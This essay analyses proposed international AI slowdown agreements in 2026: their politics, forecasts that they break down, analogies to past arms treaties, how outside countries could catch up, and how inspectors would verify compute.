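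The dividend might also give voters a reason to protect AI growth but not the limits on AI. A candidate could promise to keep the payments, drop the limits and deliver even faster growth. Voters would reject this only if they believed it was dangerous, and their fear may have faded by then. The growth forecasts may also be wrong. Mowshowitz considers them too optimistic, though he thinks the plan could survive with much less growth. A smaller dividend would still give people something to lose, but it might not make up for losing their jobs.

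### The political record of 2026

Many people who build AI now support slowing it down in some form. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter does not ask for a slowdown on a particular date. Thorbecke reports that in early September OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had agreed on common safety standards.

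Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Over five generations of models, these waits would add up to 10 to 15 months, or less if companies used the time for other necessary work. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, nevertheless called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would serve its own interests.

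OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more open-ended proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want laboratories to agree on a series of capability limits and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. This could delay superintelligence for as long as the safeguards were missing, but only if competitors cooperated.

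OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about how to measure the capabilities that a slowdown would limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If two American companies that both favour limits cannot easily agree on a measure, rival governments may find it much harder.

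The talks between the United States and China are still far from negotiations over a slowdown. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump agreed to the channel for AI incidents in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

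The talks are also tied to the trade dispute, since the United States and China held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping AI safety separate from export controls, and Thorbecke wants to protect it from the wider economic contest, so that a quarrel over trade does not end cooperation on safety. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the leaders were friendly in public but left the chip dispute unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new restrictions and changing politics in Washington could test the improvement in relations.

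Those politics changed in the November midterm elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). However, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly, and Transformer now considers strong legislation much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it. His term ends in January 2029, and in the *AI 2040* scenario a new president proposes the deal that year.

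## How likely is an agreement to break down, and how soon?

If a new American president proposed a slowdown in 2029 and China accepted, the AI Futures Project's forecasters would give the deal about an even chance of still working ten years later. They count either breakdown or impairment as failure.

Eli Lifland, who wrote the project's comparison of plans, estimates a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance that the agreement will end or become largely ineffective within five years. He thinks the two outcomes are about equally likely, which puts each at a little under one in five. He attaches wide error bars to these estimates.

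A co-author of *AI 2040* summarises the risk of the agreement breaking down within ten years as about 50 percent. Someone writing for the team in a comment under Mowshowitz's post puts the risk by 2040 at "more like 50%", and Friedman quotes roughly 48 percent. These look like three versions of one estimate, which comes from a supplement to the scenario on "deal decline". The figures here are taken from the team's summaries of that supplement, which give totals but not the method behind them. The totals exclude the separate risk that a covert project succeeds while the agreement holds.

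The scenario gives a complete halt no better prospects. Even a well-run one "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so", according to a passage from the scenario that Hamamoto quotes.

### From a total to an annual rate

A five-year risk and a ten-year risk are easier to compare as annual rates. Suppose an agreement has the same chance r of failing every year. It survives each year with probability 1 − r, and it survives n years with probability (1 − r)^n. If p is the chance that it fails at some point in those n years, then (1 − r)^n = 1 − p, and therefore

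r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

The formula gives an annual risk of 8.3 to 9.7 percent for Lifland's 35 to 40 percent chance of breakdown over five years, and 6.7 percent for a 50 percent chance over ten years. Both forecasts can be right only if the risk falls over time. Out of 100 such agreements, 35 to 40 would fail in the first five years, but only 10 to 15 of the remaining 60 to 65 would fail in the next five. That is 3.6 to 5.1 percent a year, about half the earlier rate.

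The table shows how much this matters for longer agreements. It uses the midpoint of Lifland's range, 37.5 percent in five years, and its last column extends beyond the period the forecasts cover.

| Annual risk of failure | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% throughout (the early rate continues) | 63% | 39% | 15% |
| 6.7% throughout | 71% | 50% | 25% |
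| 9.0% for five years, then 4.4% | 63% | 50% | 32% |

Even in the most favourable row, an agreement has less than a one-in-three chance of lasting the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* targets. The same row implies that a ten-year agreement would restrain AI for just under seven years on average, because some agreements would fail early and others would last the whole decade.

The fall in annual risk is less certain than it looks from the arithmetic. If the five-year risk were 29 percent instead of 35 to 40, a constant rate of 6.7 percent a year would fit both forecasts. Lifland's error bars probably include 29 percent.

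### Would an agreement become safer with age?

The average yearly risk of breakdown can fall over time even if no single agreement becomes safer. Suppose half of all possible AI agreements are fragile, with a 20 percent chance of failing each year, and the other half are sturdy, with a 1 percent chance. Nobody can tell at signing which kind they have. On these invented figures, 36 percent of agreements fail within five years and 49 percent within ten, almost exactly what the AI Futures Project forecasts. The average risk falls because most of the fragile agreements fail early, leaving a group that is about three-quarters sturdy after five years. An agreement's survival to that point is evidence that it was sturdy from the start.

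Lifland also expects the agreement itself to grow somewhat stronger over time. He thinks better AI would help governments develop technologies that stabilise it, but he is not confident, because AI progress could also destabilise it. Pressure from investors should also ease after the first few years.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues the opposite. Under Plan A, companies stop improving AI software at around the point where AI could take over AI research, but they keep adding chips. The article estimates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an uncontrolled burst of automated AI research about five times faster. A burst that would have taken a year without a deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 (25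 times faster) and less than a day if it broke down in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

Banned methods would also accumulate, and because Plan A makes research public, a country that left the deal could adopt them all at once. By the late 2030s, more countries and companies would have enough chips to try. Each government might then be tempted to break the deal first, just because it feared someone else was about to.

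Forethought also doubts that governments would carry out the threat meant to prevent this. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because its rival would hit back. Under mutually assured compute destruction, a government that caught its rival cheating would have to attack the rival's data centres, knowing it would lose its own in return. To stop the rival from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. A government could easily decide to join the race instead, and the threat would become less believable as the economy grew.

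The risk of breakdown would therefore probably fall somewhat during the first few years, if only because the weakest agreements would fail first. A low breakdown rate in the second decade is much harder to defend, because most of the fragile agreements would have failed by then, while the reward for breaking a surviving one would still be growing.

### Nine past agreements

People on both sides of the debate appeal to past treaties. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposes a treaty and describes American–Soviet arms control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as useful analogies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) draw on German and Soviet behaviour to argue that China would sign an AI agreement and then cheat. The table lists nine well-known agreements in the order they took effect.

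| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew because it would no longer accept a smaller navy than Britain and the United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | It survives, although North Korea left and several members ran secret nuclear weapons programmes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
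| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | It survives, although the Soviet Union secretly violated it from the start |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States accused Russia of violations and withdrew |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Since 1989 | It survives, and governments have tightened it several times |
| START | 1994–2009 | It ran for its full 15 years, and New START replaced it |
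| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired without a replacement |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later |

Seven of the nine agreements were still serving their main purpose ten years after they took effect. The exceptions are the Iran deal, which the United States left after little more than two years, and the Biological Weapons Convention. That failure rate of 22 percent is well below the 50 percent that the AI Futures Project expects for an AI agreement.

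The contrast is similar if only legal breakdowns count. The nine agreements have been in force for a combined total of about 250 years, and five have broken down if New START is counted as a breakdown. That is about 2 percent a year, while Lifland's estimate implies 4 to 5 percent a year for breakdown alone during an AI agreement's first five years. But the 2 percent figure depends heavily on which treaties are counted. Without the three survivors, the total falls to about 107 years and the rate rises to nearly 5 percent.

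The risk of breakdown also shows no sign of falling steadily as treaties age. The Iran deal failed early, and the next failures by age were New START at 12 years and the Washington treaty at 13. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years before the United States left.

**The Washington Naval Treaty** is probably the closest of the nine to an AI slowdown, because it included a ten-year holiday from building battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it in 1922 and later extended the holiday to the end of 1936. With a few exceptions, they kept to it. They competed instead in heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and Japan and Italy built some that exceeded even the size limit. Japan had accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. It was a rising power, and many of its naval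 officers resented this ratio. They gained influence after the invasion of Manchuria in 1931, and in December 1934 Japan refused to accept the ratio any longer and gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty. The treaty had restrained the most expensive weapons of its day for about as long as *AI 2040* needs.

American withdrawals ended three of the nine agreements, and each came early in a presidency. George W. Bush announced the end of the ABM Treaty eleven months after taking office. Trump left the Iran deal after sixteen months and announced that he would leave the INF Treaty five months later. An agreement might be fairly safe in most years and face much of its risk in the two years after a change of president, a pattern that an average annual rate would not show. For an AI agreement signed in 2029, the equivalent periods would be 2033–34 and 2037–38.

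The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes from almost 25 years of talks with Iran that vague agreements fail and precise ones do better, even if the precise ones allow more than negotiators would like. For AI, this favours a generous limit on something inspectors can count, such as chips, over a strict ban on "dangerous" capabilities. Precise wording can prevent disputes over what the rules mean, but it cannot stop a government that wants to leave. The United States left the 2015 Iran deal even though it ran to 159 pages. Trump said he would negotiate a better one, as Ploughshares' *8 Years Since the JCPOA* (2026) recalls, but eight years later the two countries have ended a war with a memorandum of understanding that Carnegie considers dangerously vague.

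An agreement can decline for years before it ends, as **New START** did. Inspectors stopped visiting nuclear bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never went back. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though it promised to respect the limits on warheads. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to those limits for a year after the treaty expired, but Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States and Russia may now increase their deployed strategic weapons for the first time in more than 35 years. New START lasted nine, twelve or fifteen years, depending on whether its end is taken to be the last inspection, the suspension or the expiry.

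**The Biological Weapons Convention** has the widest gap between how long it has stayed in force and how well it has worked. It took effect in 1975 without a system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, was already building up a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the truth in 1992. For its first seventeen years, the convention did not restrain one of the two countries that mattered most, yet a list of treaties by length would count it as a success that has lasted more than fifty years. Half of the failures Lifland expects are impairments, and some could be as hard to see as this one was.

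### Would one side keep the rules while the other cheated?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would obey an AI treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union in the 1920s and openly rejected the treaty's military limits in 1935.

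The Soviet biological programme supports their argument, but other cases do not. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles while American inspectors checked. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits of its deal until after the United States had left. These cases differ from the biological programme more in inspection than in the type of government. Versailles is also a poor comparison because the victors imposed it on Germany, whereas China would have to agree to an AI treaty and could demand the same inspections of the United States.

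A Chinese official could instead conclude from the same history that the United States tends to withdraw from agreements. Both fears are reasonable, and a treaty that addressed only one would probably not last. Inspections help against secret cheating but do little to prevent open withdrawal. Friedman makes the general point that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay.

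The agreements that lasted gave governments reasons to stay. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear power in return. Under the Montreal Protocol, industry had affordable substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Plan A takes the same approach by promising to share AI and wealth.

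Governments can also repair an agreement after a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down, and the treaty lasted another twelve years. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and the following year researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The scientists didn't need permission to inspect any sites because they could measure the gas in the air. A secret AI project would leave no such trace, although a large one would use a lot of electricity.

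### Why an AI agreement might be different

Nine agreements are too few to settle the question. Even if they were a random sample, two failures in nine would be compatible with a true ten-year failure rate anywhere from 3 to 60 percent. That range includes the AI Futures Project's 50 percent, but also 10 percent.

The nine agreements are not a random sample either. They are all famous, and agreements tend to become famous through great success or dramatic failure. Four are between Washington and Moscow, so several of the endings reflect the same decline in relations. The list also includes only deals that governments concluded. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work everywhere under international control. The plan might have been very fragile, but the figures leave it out because the Soviet Union never accepted it.

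Slow negotiation probably filters out weak agreements too. START took nine years to negotiate, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a proposal for halting AI published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *AI 2040*, governments conclude the deal within a year. A deal made that quickly during a crisis might leave many disagreements unsettled, and these could later break or weaken it.

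An AI slowdown would also require companies to give up profits and the leading country to give up what might be a decisive advantage. By contrast, limits on battleships and missiles saved governments money, and the nuclear treaties left each side with more than enough weapons to deter an attack. This difference alone is a good reason to expect a higher breakdown rate than the 2 percent a year in the treaty record.

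An AI agreement could also break down with little warning. The ABM and INF treaties required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other side time to respond, and Friedman would include withdrawal periods in an AI agreement too. But if AI systems could complete the remaining work on superintelligence in weeks, a government that wanted to win the race would have little reason to give notice. Failure would also be harder to reverse. START expired fourteen months before New START took effect, and neither country rushed to build more warheads in between. After a gap that long between two AI agreements, superintelligence might already exist.

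An AI agreement should be more stable than most arms treaties in one respect, because a country that secretly built a misaligned superintelligence could become its first victim. Extra missiles don't endanger the country that builds them. Governments that believed superintelligence was this dangerous would have an incentive to comply even if they could cheat undetected, which few arms treaties have offered. Soviet leaders had some of the same incentive when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, since germs can infect the country that makes them, but they pursued a secret weapons program anyway because they thought they could control the danger.

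## How long could a slowdown last if some countries stayed outside it?

A country that never signed an agreement could cause it to fail, even if every member kept to it. If the leading countries slow down and an outsider does not, their lead shrinks. Once it is gone, they must either speed up again or let the outsider move ahead.

### The lead formula

Suppose the leading country halts AI development while an outsider carries on. The outsider draws level after a time T:

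T = L(1 − k)/s

L is the lead, k is the share of it that the outsider closes through theft, copying or published research, and s is the outsider's speed relative to the leader's pace before the halt. If the lead is nine months and the outsider closes one third of it, six months of work remain. That work would take the outsider 12 months at half the leader's earlier pace, or two years at a quarter of it.

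If the leader slows down instead of stopping, the difference between the two speeds replaces s. A leader that continued at a quarter of its earlier pace would stay ahead of the half-speed outsider for 24 months, compared with 12 if it stopped, provided the outsider copied none of the leader's new work.

T covers only the time the outsider needs to reach the leader's old frontier. If superintelligence were another two years beyond that at the leader's old pace, the half-speed outsider would need four more years to reach it, or five in all. Without the halt, the leader would have reached it in two years, so the halt would have delayed superintelligence by three years. But the leader would have to stay halted for the last four of those five years while a rival moved ahead. Few governments would do that, so T is probably the better guide to how long the halt would last.

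The formula also assumes that the outsider's speed stays constant, but automated AI research could make that assumption badly wrong. Suppose that after six months, the outsider in the first example builds AI systems that double its speed. It has done three months' worth of work by then and finishes the other three at full speed, so it catches up after nine months instead of 12. It might even get those systems from the leader. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling their existing ones, Chinese engineers could use them for AI research.

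Automation can also help the leader. If AI systems had already sped up its research before the halt, the leader might have made more progress in the last few months than in the whole previous year. An outsider without such systems would then need far longer than those few months to make the same progress.

### How far behind is China?

On general tests, the best publicly available Chinese models are about three months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared proprietary models with open-weight (downloadable) ones. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day without a better open-weight release.

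Other tests give very different estimates of the gap. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. But the newspaper is state-owned, and a percentage gap in test scores does not show how many months of work it represents. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its main index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an article on why American models are ahead again, reports that Kimi ranked fourth in the world on the old version. On the new one Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qi, who runs an AI business, thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work.

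Cybersecurity tests also show a wider gap. In July, a British and American study gave the earlier Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). By October, the best open-weight model performed about as well as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Governments worry most about these abilities, so six months may be a better figure for L than three. All of these comparisons use released models, and companies in either country may have better private ones.

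The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

**Chips.** China is much further behind in hardware. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's best AI chip of 2026 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chip has half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Huawei is roughly four years behind. Huawei will also make only 1.5 million chips this year, while Nvidia will make about six million. Because its chips are fewer and weaker, Huawei will add about 1/25 as much new compute as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030.

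The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, about seven times China's share of about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The gap between the two countries' largest single sites is wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much compute.

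### Why the gaps differ

The two compute ratios differ partly because they count different things. The 25-to-one ratio compares what two companies make in a single year, while the seven-to-one ratio compares all the compute the two countries have received since 2022, and China's share includes a lot of Nvidia chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world adds about 2.5 times as much new AI compute each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a 25-fold gap equals about three and a half years of growth, and a sevenfold gap about two.

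China has places to put chips but is short of advanced ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds and China over 24. American export controls are a large part of the reason for the chip shortage, because they restrict sales of the best chips and of the lithography machines that print the densest circuits. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce such machines of its own until after 2030.

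China is two years behind in compute but only three to six months behind in models. Qi attributes the smaller gap in models to Chinese companies' better algorithms and more efficient training. Matching a result also takes fewer experiments once someone else has shown it is possible. But the gap is smaller partly because Chinese companies use American chips and learn from American models.

### How much of China's speed comes from the United States?

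*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a December post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), argues that the present gap matters less for planning a slowdown than what the gap would become if the United States slowed down. The post divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on China's own compute, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, copying and the use of American models.

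Trade data suggest that $3 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips that American companies could not legally sell to China. At the time, US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

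The third route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese companies have set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is relatively easy to stop.

American open-weight releases probably help the best Chinese companies less. Raschka found that in December the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further behind than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading Chinese companies therefore have little to gain from downloading Ergo.

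In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. In May Anthropic had suggested that closing these routes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so its figure is best treated as optimistic. All three are forecasts. It's too early to see the effect of the new rules in any Chinese model, and chips already in China will keep working.

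In the lead formula, better security and a crackdown on distillation reduce k, the share of the lead that leaks away, while chip controls reduce s, the speed at which China can cover the rest. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, up from seven times today. That would lengthen T by about half if speed depended on compute alone.

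A halt would also limit how far distillation could take a Chinese company. It can keep following American companies for as long as they improve their models, but if they stopped, distillation could only bring it up to the existing frontier.

### If China stayed outside

Suppose the United States and its allies halted AI development with a six-month lead over China and lost a third of that lead, leaving four months. Chinese companies have roughly kept pace with American ones over the past few years. If they could maintain that pace without new American models to learn from, they would catch up in four months.

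Countries outside the slowdown would probably do AI research more slowly than America could, but nobody knows how much more slowly. China, for example, has about a seventh of America's compute. If research speed were proportional to compute, work that would take America four months would take China about 29. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, so that four times as many chips doubled the pace, the same work would take China about 11 months. Both rules are guesses, though most researchers would expect some diminishing returns to compute.

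The Chinese government could also shorten the time by pooling its companies' chips. American compute is divided among several rival companies. If the leading one uses a quarter of it, it has about 18 percent of the world's total, and a single Chinese project with 10 percent would have more than half as much. The same two rules then give only five to seven months. That is close to the six months Scher and colleagues expect from an American pause, and within the two to nine months Greenblatt assumes for a single company.

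The US should therefore expect a slowdown it leads to last less than a year unless it first stops countries outside it from getting chips, model outputs and stolen research. If that worked very well, the slowdown could last two or even three years, which is about what Greenblatt assumes when the US government secures the lead. The same measures would make it harder to bring China into an agreement later, since Chinese officials already suspect that safety talks are a form of containment.

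The American companies would also have to slow down together. On the revised Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are only three points behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic stopped by itself, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before a Chinese company did.

### The surgical pause

If a lead allows a pause of only a few months, the timing matters a great deal. In 2023, people debating whether to pause AI discussed a "surgical pause", in which the leader would carry on until it was about to build dangerous AI, then stop for slightly less time than its lead. A leader two years ahead would stop for a little under two years and still finish first.

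The argument for waiting is that alignment researchers learn more from experiments on advanced systems than on weak ones, so a month of safety work just before AI becomes dangerous should be worth more than a month today. The leading developer could also slow down without a treaty, and OpenAI and DeepMind have both promised to do something similar in the past.

The weakness is that nobody knows how large the lead is or when best to use it. In late 2026, public tests gave estimates of three to seven months for the gap between the United States and China, and Raschka's estimate rose by almost half in one month. A government would also have to guess what its rivals had not made public. Suppose it thought it was nine months ahead but was only three months ahead. If it paused for nine months while its rival worked at full speed, it would restart six months behind.

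The timing could go wrong in a similar way. Dangerous abilities are hard to predict, and automated research might carry a company past the critical point in a few weeks, when a pause would no longer serve its purpose. But stopping a year too early uses up the lead on weaker systems. Supporters of a surgical pause advised caution about both when to pause and for how long. In practice, this means a shorter pause that starts sooner, which loses much of the benefit.

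### If the United States and China joined and others did not

The situation is very different if the United States and China both sign and the outsiders are countries such as India, Russia, the Gulf states or some of Europe. These outsiders would lack chips, but they would not start far behind in models, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and an agreement could not recall the copies. Open-weight releases therefore matter more here than they do between the United States and China.

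If 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and 10 percent to China, about 18 percent went everywhere else. Everlyn and colleagues count data centres of all kinds, including those that do no AI work, and find about 15 gigawatts of capacity in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and two in Latin America. Much of this capacity belongs to American cloud companies, or to countries such as Japan that would probably join a slowdown.

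The table applies the lead formula to a single outside project. The assumptions are that four months of work remain after copying and that the leading American company had 18 percent of the world's AI compute before the halt. The range comes from the same two guesses about compute and speed.

| Project's share of the world's AI compute | If speed grows with the square root of compute | If speed is proportional to compute |
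|---|---|---|
| 6% (a third of everything outside the United States and China) | 7 months | 1 year |
| 3% | 10 months | 2 years |
| 1% | 17 months | 6 years |
| 0.3% | 2½ years | 20 years |

The scenario in the first row should worry negotiators, but it is unlikely, because dozens of governments would have to take control of chips that now serve paying customers and put them all into one project. A single country with 1 percent of the world's compute or less is more realistic. It would need between a year and a half and several decades to reach the old frontier, and longer to reach superintelligence. These estimates are too short for a country with little experience of training large models, because it could have a model's weights without knowing how to build a better one.

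Countries outside the slowdown would struggle to get more chips, because the United States and China could use their control over the supply to block exports. Huawei is not much of an alternative even now. In September it shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A slowdown might reduce that demand and leave Huawei with chips to spare, so the agreement would have to cover exports explicitly.

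Building a new chip industry would take much longer. China has spent heavily on its own chip industry for over a decade and is still about four years behind. India has many engineers and the Gulf states have money and energy, but both depend on imported chips. Russia has a weak chip industry and is under Western sanctions. India, the Gulf states or Russia would probably need well over ten years.

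Europe is in a stronger position because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which every leading chip factory uses. If the Netherlands stayed outside the slowdown, it could in principle supply other countries outside it. But ASML depends on American parts, including the light sources in those machines, and a new chip factory would still take years to build and run well. The United States and China would have good reason to bring in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan before signing any agreement.

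A country outside the agreement could develop AI faster by attracting companies and researchers from member countries. Chinese developers have already trained models in South-East Asia to get around American rules, and American developers could move to the Gulf to get around a treaty. An agreement could limit this by applying to its members' companies wherever they operate, and by counting the chips they own abroad.

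If it did both, a slowdown that included the United States and China could probably last at least two years before a determined outsider reached the old frontier, and perhaps ten or more if no large group of outsiders pooled their chips. Scher and colleagues' guess of "a couple of years" for a halt without worldwide enforcement is at the low end of this range. The two governments could use that time to bring in the remaining countries.

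## Could a secret project cut a slowdown short?

A government could also sign an agreement and break it in secret. One author of *AI 2040* estimates about a 20 percent risk that a covert project overtakes the deal within ten years. This includes projects that are only on course to overtake it but force the other parties to respond. To get that far, a government would have to hide enough chips, make fast enough progress with them and avoid discovery for years.

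### How inspectors would look for hidden chips

Frontier AI requires a lot of specialised hardware, which makes compute one of the most promising things for governments to check, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell the chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares these rules to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax.

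Once production and sales records had shown how many chips to look for, inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. In the factories, they would count parts at several stages of production and check that defective ones were destroyed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends focusing on chips more than on secret data centres, because a hidden site may be hard to spot.

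Chips could eventually report their location. Each chip would answer signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer would show that the chip was near the server. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require chips with better protection against tampering.

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Under a method called compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips run. Inspectors rerun some of these jobs on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. If verified jobs account for nearly all the chips' working hours, too few hours remain for a forbidden training run.

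Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, as they have under other agreements. A member of the MIRI team notes that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier progress. Inspectors could check what those few hundred were working on, but this would reveal much less once AI systems did most of the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute that don't depend on another country's cooperation.

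### How ready are these methods?

Governments could start counting chips immediately, but they are not yet ready to check what the chips are doing without exposing company secrets. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, estimates that with a serious effort governments could verify work in data centres within a few years, by installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that both sides had checked. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated the wait at one to two years.

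Engineering work on monitoring is still at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which describes a monitoring system for rival states, is a working draft whose author invites engineers and policy experts to point out mistakes. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo expects the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre.

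AI Frontiers argues that governments do not need to wait for new technology, because they could place inspectors inside AI companies to read messages, code and work logs. Most AI companies already keep detailed records of what their staff and computers do. The inspectors would see trade secrets, but AI Frontiers argues that rival governments can steal most of those anyway.

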